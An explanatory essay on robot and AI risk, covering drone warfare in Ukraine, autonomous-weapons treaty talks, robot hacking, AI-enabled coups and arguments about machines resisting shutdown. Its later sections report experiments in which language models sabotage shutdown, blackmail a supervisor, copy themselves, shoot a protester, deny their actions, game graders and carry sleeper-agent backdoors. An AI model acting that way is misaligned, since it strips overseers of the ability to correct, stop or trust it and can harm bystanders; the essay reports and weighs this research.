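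The 4,000 cars shared a fault, but they did not all crash, because the fault mattered only when a car met a closed freeway ramp. The incidents came one at a time, which gave people a chance to notice. A fault is much more dangerous if it takes effect everywhere at once. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to suspend services. If an update cut off the balance control of a million humanoids, they would all fall over within minutes. If one in a hundred had a person beside it, 10,000 people would be hit. That would be terrible, but far short of millions of deaths, and the world currently has only tens of thousands of humanoids. This estimate does not cover armed machines.

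Manufacturers can restore much of the independence by sending an update to a small part of the fleet and waiting before they send it to the rest. They can also give each robot a simple safety controller that the update cannot change. Both precautions are ordinary, and both would also make it harder for a hacker to take over a whole fleet through the update system.

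## Could people use robots to kill or rule on a large scale?

Robot accidents rarely add up to a disaster because they usually happen independently. But people who use robots as weapons can send thousands of them to attack at once. The robots only have to follow orders and don't need aims of their own.

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what armed robots can do. Most of the robots there are drones, aircraft with no pilot on board. A typical example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Its pilot sits several kilometres away, sees through its camera and flies it into the target. A program on board keeps it level and turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds, so it is a robot, but it has almost no autonomy.

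### Robots in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). Its defence ministry says that drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October. The Ukrainian General Staff attributed 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties in September to drones, or about 70%, as Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov puts drones' share of strikes at 95% in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), but this is not a share of casualties, because a strike can hit a vehicle or an empty trench.

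All these figures come from a party to the war. The ministry says that every casualty is on video and that a government body checks the recordings. But units earn points for confirmed casualties and spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. Ukraine's counts also conflict. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026), one count puts the number of Russian ground robots hit in 2026 alone at over 4,000, while the General Staff's total since 2022 is 3,213.

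Russian sources support the general picture, if not the exact numbers. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* cites Russian military bloggers, who estimate that soldiers reaching certain parts of the front survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine provides a neutral count of civilian casualties. Its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed at least 68 civilians and injured 380 in October, or 19% of the month's civilian casualties. Long-range missiles and drones, which the mission counts together, killed 177 and injured 1,108. The true totals are probably higher, because the mission could not check most of the deaths that Russian authorities reported in Russia and the occupied territories.

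Ground robots mostly carry supplies. Drones make driving within about 20 km of the front so dangerous that Ukraine now sends uncrewed vehicles. These vehicles completed 31,398 missions in October, over four times as many as in January, according to defence ministry figures in Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). On some missions, they evacuated wounded soldiers, laid or cleared mines, or attacked Russian positions.

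Ukraine has captured at least one position using only drones and ground robots, according to The Decoder's *ukraine captures a russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A larger attack near the town of Lyman failed, if Russian Telegram reports from early November are right. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, those reports described 28 ground robots: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank weapons each, and eight rolling bombs. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, says Russian drones stopped them, but he doubts the defeat will matter much because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

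### How much do the weapons decide for themselves?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Most drones in Ukraine do not meet that definition because a person selects the target, although many do part of the job themselves. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and marks the target on the screen. Software then steers the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A long-range drone may fly for hours without a pilot, but it follows a route to a place that somebody chose before take-off. Janes, a defence-intelligence company, quotes a Russian security source as saying that most of the Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia work this way.

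Terminal guidance has spread quickly. Of nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that the guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. The Decoder reports that one company's guidance module costs only $50 to $100.

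Full autonomy is much rarer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian programmer describes the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", and another developer says both sides have the capability to go further but do not use it widely.

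Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Those designs would be autonomous weapons. The strike on Kyiv doesn't prove that Russia is letting drones select their own targets, because a drone can guide itself to an address that a person chose. Wreckage may not settle the question either, since a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can carry the same camera and chip as one that doesn't.

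Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, fears AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, however, predicts that hardware limits will prevent full autonomy. That prediction is more plausible for cheap FPV drones than for large ones, which can carry better computers.

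### One operator, a million weapons

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons will become weapons of mass destruction. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot for each attack, so an army can attack only as many targets at once as it has pilots. If the weapons choose their own targets, that limit disappears, and one person can launch ten or ten million. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell estimated that a shipping container could hold a million small weapons, each with just enough explosive to kill one person at close range. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials and would leave cities standing. They could also pick out victims by sex, age or apparent ethnicity.

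Cost would not stop a government from using drones to kill on a large scale. Ukraine's budget works out at about 3,300 euros per drone, so a million would cost around 3.3 billion euros, and tiny ones might be much cheaper. A terrorist group with a million euros could buy about 300 at the same price, which might be enough for a massacre but not for a catastrophe.

A million weapons would kill a million people only if nearly every one killed someone, and drones in Ukraine fall far short of that rate. If the 9 million drones arrived evenly over the year, Ukraine would have had about 7.5 million by late October, or roughly 25 for each Russian casualty that its ministry reports. This comparison is crude, because many drones only scout or attack vehicles, and soldiers hide and shoot back. Civilians caught by surprise in a street would be much easier to kill.

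Range is a more serious obstacle. A palm-sized drone can fly for only minutes, so somebody would have to bring the container close to the victims. Ukrainian long-range drones hit a target almost 3,000 km away in November, but they are large and better suited to attacking buildings than individuals. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled smaller drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near air bases. By its government's account, it used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, after a year and a half of preparation. Smuggling can work, but it is not easy on the scale Russell describes.

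Other countries would also struggle to cut off the supply of parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and traced more than half to companies based in the United States, despite American export controls. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. Suppliers of communications have more power over today's drones. In November, new restrictions took effect on Starshield, a military satellite service run by the American company SpaceX. Within three days, all Ukrainian missions using it had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska. Restricting communications would not stop a weapon that needs no link to its operator.

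It would also escape jamming, so defenders would have to destroy it or block its path. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, says his country shoots down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026), but he still called the other 20% "a bloody awful situation for us". If defenders achieved the same rate against a million small drones, 200,000 would get through, and few cities could fire at close to a million targets. Walls would help more, because a few grams of explosive can't break into a concrete building. Many people could therefore survive indoors, though not indefinitely.

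Russell's "one operator" would also need many workers to build a million drones, fit the explosives, charge the batteries and drive the containers into place. Autonomy removes the need for pilots but not for these workers, any of whom might reveal the plan or refuse to help.

Still, autonomous weapons would greatly reduce the number of people needed for a massacre. In Rwanda in 1994, well over a hundred thousand people took part in murdering at least half a million others, mostly with machetes and guns, in about a hundred days. A government with autonomous weapons might need only a few thousand people to do the same. No army has shown that it can find and kill individuals on that scale without pilots, and nuclear weapons remain a much faster way to kill millions. But Ukraine already buys drones by the million, and software for choosing targets is improving. For a government, most of the obstacles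 to Russell's scenario are practical ones that money and time could overcome.

### Hijacked robots

Small groups have long used military robots. Singer (2009), in *Prepare for the Robot Wars*, noted that Hezbollah had flown at least four drones against Israel, and that insurgents in Iraq had captured an American bomb-disposal robot and turned it into a moving bomb. A group that cannot afford a fleet of robots might try to steal one by hacking its software.

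In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that gave an attacker full control of several commercial robots made by Unitree, including robot dogs and the G1 humanoid. A hijacked robot could spread the attack to others nearby. The researchers said they had warned Unitree months earlier and that it had stopped replying. After they went public, the company said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

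Household robots have also had security flaws. In 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. Researchers had already reported flaws in the company's products. Ecovacs at first told customers they had little to worry about, and later promised security updates. Early in 2026 a man who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller found that he could access about 7,000 others. DJI fixed the flaw with an update.

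In each of these cases one weakness affected a whole product line, so an attacker could reach thousands of robots with little more effort than reaching one. An attacker can also wait until the fleet is large before exploiting a weakness, whereas a shared accidental fault appears whenever conditions trigger it. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, mainly because the robots were weak. As robots get stronger, makers will have to fix such flaws sooner, and their record of waiting for bad publicity before acting is not encouraging.

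### The case for robot weapons

Robots reduce the risk to soldiers. Most of October's 31,398 ground missions replaced journeys that would have put a driver at great risk, and the Ukrainian defence ministry says the vehicles help "to minimize the risk to humans on the front". Robots also help a country with fewer soldiers hold off a larger army. If a ban on autonomous weapons worked, it could favour the side more willing to lose people.

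Drones can also be precise. The pilot of an FPV drone can turn it away if a child walks into view, which is impossible with a falling bomb. Glide bombs killed 92 civilians and injured 331 in October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger, and it can hold fire until its target is confirmed because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it first.

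Arkin's argument depends on software that can recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier under battlefield conditions, and no army has publicly shown that it has such software. Precision also protects civilians only if the user wants to spare them. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately hunted civilians, which Russia denies. The drones' cameras made the killing easier. A government that loses fewer of its own soldiers may also be more willing to start or continue a war, so a weapon that reduces deaths in each battle could still increase the total.

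### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons had a clear majority before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

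Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the majority gave way to win them over.

| Time | Proposed text |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate, with a draft protocol ready by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
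| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting this instrument, and governments will not decide whether it should be binding until afterwards, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. During the conference, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had called for rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

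Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia invaded Ukraine.

A general ban on autonomous weapons would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous overnight. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a stockpile of a million tiny weapons made to kill individuals, so a ban on those would be easier to verify. It would also cover the weapons that Russell fears most.

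### Soldiers who can refuse

An army of robots that always obeyed would remove a check on power, because human soldiers can refuse orders. Such refusals have stopped coups before. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, a general declined to lead his troops against protesters, but the government removed him and found others who would shoot. Even so, a ruler needs enough soldiers and police willing to obey, and an order to fire on their own neighbours is hard to carry out.

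*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could exploit this. It considers software as well as robots, because a coup also needs planners, officials and engineers.

1. AI systems become good enough to replace many of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires.
2. Governments put them into armies and ministries quickly, for fear of falling behind rivals.
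3. A small group gains control of them. A head of state might order systems that obey one person instead of the law. Insiders at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty, which could spread to later systems that the first ones help to create. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.
4. The group seizes power. It might use an automated army, build a force of its own, or let an elected leader dismantle the checks on the office one by one.
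5. The same systems then police the population, so the group needs few human supporters to stay in charge.

They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

Robots are still far from replacing the people needed to use physical force. Ukraine's robots need pilots, mechanics and people to load them, and today's humanoids are too few and too weak to hold a city. A general attempting a coup with such machines would still need the cooperation of thousands of people.

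But a coup does not require a whole army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. If he is right, a coup leader with a few thousand reliable machines in the capital might persuade the rest of the army to stay in its barracks. The danger could therefore arise well before armies are fully automated.

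A secret loyalty would have to survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, however, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden aim, and three identified the aim. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Outside inspectors would probably need that access, and a company with something to hide would be reluctant to give it.

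Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend independent checks of this kind. They also recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, and that armies avoid depending on a single supplier or giving a few people control of all their machines. Training machines to refuse would partly restore the check that human soldiers provide. But somebody would have to decide which orders count as unlawful, and generals may not want weapons that can refuse orders. Dividing control avoids these problems because it does not rely on machines to identify unlawful orders.

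A ruler with obedient soldiers would still need other people to keep working. During the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin, and the German army declined to defend the elected government. Workers responded with a general strike, and many civil servants refused to carry out the plotters' orders. The city lost its trams, electricity and water, and the coup failed within days. Robot soldiers would not have saved the coup unless other machines could have run the power stations and the ministries.

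## Why would a machine turn against people, and could they switch it off?

People can do enormous harm with robots that have no aims of their own, but a revolt would require machines that had a reason to act against people and that people could not stop. In films, that reason is usually a will to survive, which Singer also put first among his conditions for a robot revolt.

### Intelligence without instinct

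Sceptics reply that nobody needs to build a will to survive into a machine. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known version of this argument in their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns or sharp claws do, but it does not supply the goal. Animals try to stay alive because natural selection weeded out those that didn't, and some fight for rank because rank helps them breed.

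Zador and LeCun suggest that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. A species descended from elephants might not make that connection. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop an instinct for survival or power. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on this argument, points out that it implies people might have to fear intelligent beings that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not ones they built themselves.

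The philosopher Maarten Boudry applies similar reasoning to recent reports of AI systems deceiving people. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that these systems only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot professing undying love only appears to be in love, because there is no creature behind the words whose survival is at stake.

The argument works well against the film version of the threat, in which a computer wants to rule because it has become clever enough, but it is weaker against other versions. Zador and LeCun say that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which assumes that engineers can set the goals reliably. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust it until it scores well in training, then test it to find out how it behaves. Training is also a form of selection, although it selects for high scores instead of offspring. If systems that find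 a way around interruptions score higher than systems that give up, training will favour systems that avoid interruption, even if nobody intends it. Boudry's point matters less for safety than for philosophy, because a machine that only imitates deception can still cause the same harm as a real deceiver. He accepts that the imitation can be worrying enough.

### Fetching the coffee

The standard reply to the sceptics is that even a machine indifferent to its own existence would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish its job. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Stuart Russell later summarised it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

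The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Those he lists include staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its thinking, developing technology and gaining resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and would be at less risk of being stopped if nobody could interfere.

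Bostrom combines this with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Zador and LeCun start from nearly the same premise and conclude that people can give a clever machine a harmless goal. Bostrom concludes that people can't rely on a clever machine to have good goals, and that many harmless-looking goals lead to dangerous behaviour. The two sides therefore disagree about whether harmless goals stay harmless when a very capable machine pursues them.

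Several philosophers think Bostrom claims too much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it takes a lot of effort and is unlikely to work. To predict what a machine will do, we also need to know the effort and resources each action would require.

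Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she would make some choices more often than chance, such as picking one of four options more than a quarter of the time. He proves that whenever two acts have different expected results, infinitely many possible desires would lead her to prefer the first act and infinitely many would lead her to prefer the second. So rationality alone never determines what she will do, though it can make some choices more likely.

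Gallow finds that Sia is more likely than chance to choose acts that leave less to luck, acts that keep her desires as they are, and acts that give her more choices later. To illustrate the last of these, suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a corridor with three rooms, and Sia is equally likely to prefer any of the four. Her favourite room is then behind the second door three times out of four. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such, although the bias towards more choices may favour them in particular decisions. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

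This is a good objection to the claim that a machine would seek power *whatever* it wanted, but it works less well against the coffee example, because engineers don't pick goals at random. Gallow describes a Sia whose only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would have no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology, since both would delay the milk, but it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the shop. Instrumental convergence therefore seems to give us more reason to expect a machine to resist interruption until its task is done than to expect it to try to take over the world.

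Other critics dispute particular items on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must protect its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Gallow does find a bias towards preserving desires, so the critics disagree on this point. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

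Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question how far an AI system's desire for power would go. States seek power too, but they do not usually try to wipe out all their competitors, perhaps partly because they care a little about the people in rival states. An AI system might likewise value power, but too little to seek human extinction.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an AI system may have many goals at once. An assistant with the goal of finishing a report may also have the goal of doing what people ask, which gives it a reason to stop when asked. To show that shutdown is a serious problem for human survival, someone would have to show that a machine would resist even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe that ruined most goals involving people. On this view, the danger depends on what other goals a machine has and how strong they are. Researchers have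 to test actual systems to find that out, because philosophers can't discover it by reasoning about rational agents in general.

### What happened when researchers pressed the button

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 it gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems to solve. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some interfered with the shutdown and carried on. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) did so between 88% and 95% of the time.

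The models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that being shut down was more important. When Palisade told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. The team's write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, traces the behaviour to unclear instructions. The model was told both to solve the problems and to let the shutdown happen, but not which mattered more. The team changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

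| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Let the shutdown happen at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems first, and shut down afterwards | 100% |

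The 7% makes the model look worse than it was, because the team counted any other action as a refusal, including looking around first or trying to hand in unfinished work. The bottom two results are the most informative, because a model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it faced deletion and kept resisting after it finished its work, and this model did neither. With the clearest instructions, o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, also never resisted in 500 runs each. In a small replication by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs when told simply to allow shutdown, and in none with Google DeepMind's wording.

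Differences in wording explain much of the apparent conflict between this and Palisade's finding that explicit instructions did not always work. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own test, they worked less well than the team's instructions. The team concluded that neither set of results is strong evidence of a wish to survive, and that both point instead to a risk of accidents, in which a machine given unclear orders does harm that neither it nor its user intended.

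A reader commented under the write-up that this is still instrumental convergence, because the model worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and acted on that. In the reader's view, clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. A member of the team replied that the results show only a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a particular shutdown blocks a particular task, and not a general tendency to stay on. Both descriptions fit the data. Russell's coffee argument requires only the narrow form, so the tests support it more than they support the scenario in *The Terminator*. But the reader is right that users can't list in advance every unwanted shortcut that might help a machine finish a job.

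A machine that allowed shutdown in all 1,000 test runs might still resist sometimes. If its true rate of resistance were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs. That rate would hardly matter for one machine that people rarely switch off, but it would mean about 3,000 failures across a million shutdowns.

### The robot dog and the delivery robot

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* repeated the group's earlier demonstration with a physical machine. A language model steered a robot dog around a room it had to patrol, seeing through the dog's camera. Pressing a red button in the room would shut the robot down. When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes interfered with the software that carried out the shutdown. It prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in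 simulation.

Resisting shutdown in three of only ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the robot may have resisted as often as the model did in simulation. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer, but in simulation it still sometimes happened. The demonstration shows that a model which resists shutdown on a computer can also do so while controlling a robot. It doesn't show a different motive, since the model again had an unfinished task. The dog could prevent its shutdown only because the button worked through software the model could change. A switch that cut the battery's connection to the motors would have stopped it every time.

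In one of the more theatrical tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional company emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another, described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a chatbot had orders to promote renewable energy at all costs. It then learned from an email that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and was therefore shutting it down. The same email described how the chatbot could copy itself elsewhere. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do".

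Quanta Magazine is sceptical, with some reason. The experimenters supplied the motive and the means of escape, and left the model to connect the two. The model had also learned from many human stories in which a threatened machine does the same. When the magazine questioned Hinton, he fell back on the argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will see that it has to survive. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it is more modest than the claim that machines share people's desire to live.

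A machine can also hurt people when nobody is threatening to turn it off. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put language models in control of a simulated armed delivery robot. When a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then went on with the delivery. In a scene where a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone in either scene, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. But shooting the protester fits the coffee argument, because the protester was an obstacle to the task, just as the off switch was in Palisade's tests.

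Sometimes the machine doesn't understand what it is doing. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations. The models nearly always gave safe answers when the situations were described in writing. But when the same models controlled a simulated robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenes to expose failures, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such things would happen in a real home. They show that a model's good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot.

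### Working for the grader

A machine might also come to pursue the approval that people used to train it, instead of the things they approved of. In reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method also used to teach robots to walk, an automated grader scores each attempt at a task. The grader is supposed to reward what the developers want, so a model can do well either by learning what they want or by learning to predict what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, and the developers can't tell which one they have by watching it.

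Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model cares about its developers' wishes or its score. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cared about its developers' wishes should have followed the leadership's preference in both cases, and one that cared about its score should have followed the grader's.

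The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. When the late version believed honesty would score well, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the leadership in that scenario preferred a finished task.

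Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in choices with no moral content, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, its developers and an invented European law as training went on. Its choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right one. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its tendency to follow the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

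These results have limits. The public never used these versions of o3, and the researchers claim only to have measured reward-seeking in the kinds of task they tested. They also had to make the model believe odd things, and the documents they used to do this may have affected it in ways they did not notice. For instance, both sets of documents made the early version break its promises much less often, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Still, these limits don't easily explain the rise in reward-seeking over a single training run, and AI companies are doing more of this kind of training.

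A model that seeks high scores need not hate anyone or care whether it exists. If it believes that its grader rewards accepting shutdown, it will accept shutdown. It would therefore pass every shutdown test, but it would have no reason to behave well once it concluded that nobody was grading it. Some models already suspect when they are being tested. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not immediately comply with a shutdown message, it considered whether the message was part of the puzzle. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model reasons that it should side with the users because graders will reward that.

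### The off-switch game

If a machine resists shutdown because it is sure of its task, one remedy is to build in some uncertainty about that task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical analysis of a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot has a plan and three options: act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off; or announce the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

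Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, if the person knows which kind of plan it is. The person lets a good plan go ahead and stops a bad one.

Waiting is the best option by 6 points. The robot accepts the off switch because it needs the information in the person's decision, not because it is obedient. If a person who understands the plan switches the robot off, that is evidence that the plan was bad, which a power cut would not be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never gains by disabling its switch if the person always chooses correctly.

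However, the more often a person stops a good plan or allows a bad one, the less the robot gains by waiting for that person's decision. If the robot becomes confident, a much lower error rate is enough to eliminate the benefit.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
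| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any errors at all |

At 60% confidence, a robot does better by consulting even a rather poor judge. If the judge is hopeless, the robot would switch itself off, because acting has a negative value. At 99%, it does better by ignoring anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty. At 100%, the person can't tell it anything and can only get in the way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms in a more realistic model that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when people are imperfectly rational.

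A machine should sometimes resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be more dangerous with an off switch within the child's reach. A machine that saw all people as toddlers would apply the same reasoning to everyone, and a very capable machine might have some grounds for doing so. Designers can't fix this by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that such a robot would be too inefficient to be useful, because it would keep stopping to ask. If a robot could find out what people want by some other means, it might do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to carry on.

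The larger limitation is that the game assumes a robot whose only aim is to serve the person. A robot built to maximize a score or fetch coffee would learn nothing relevant to its goal from someone reaching for the switch. The game therefore shows how a machine with the right basic aim could stay correctable while unsure exactly what the person wants, but not how to give it that aim.

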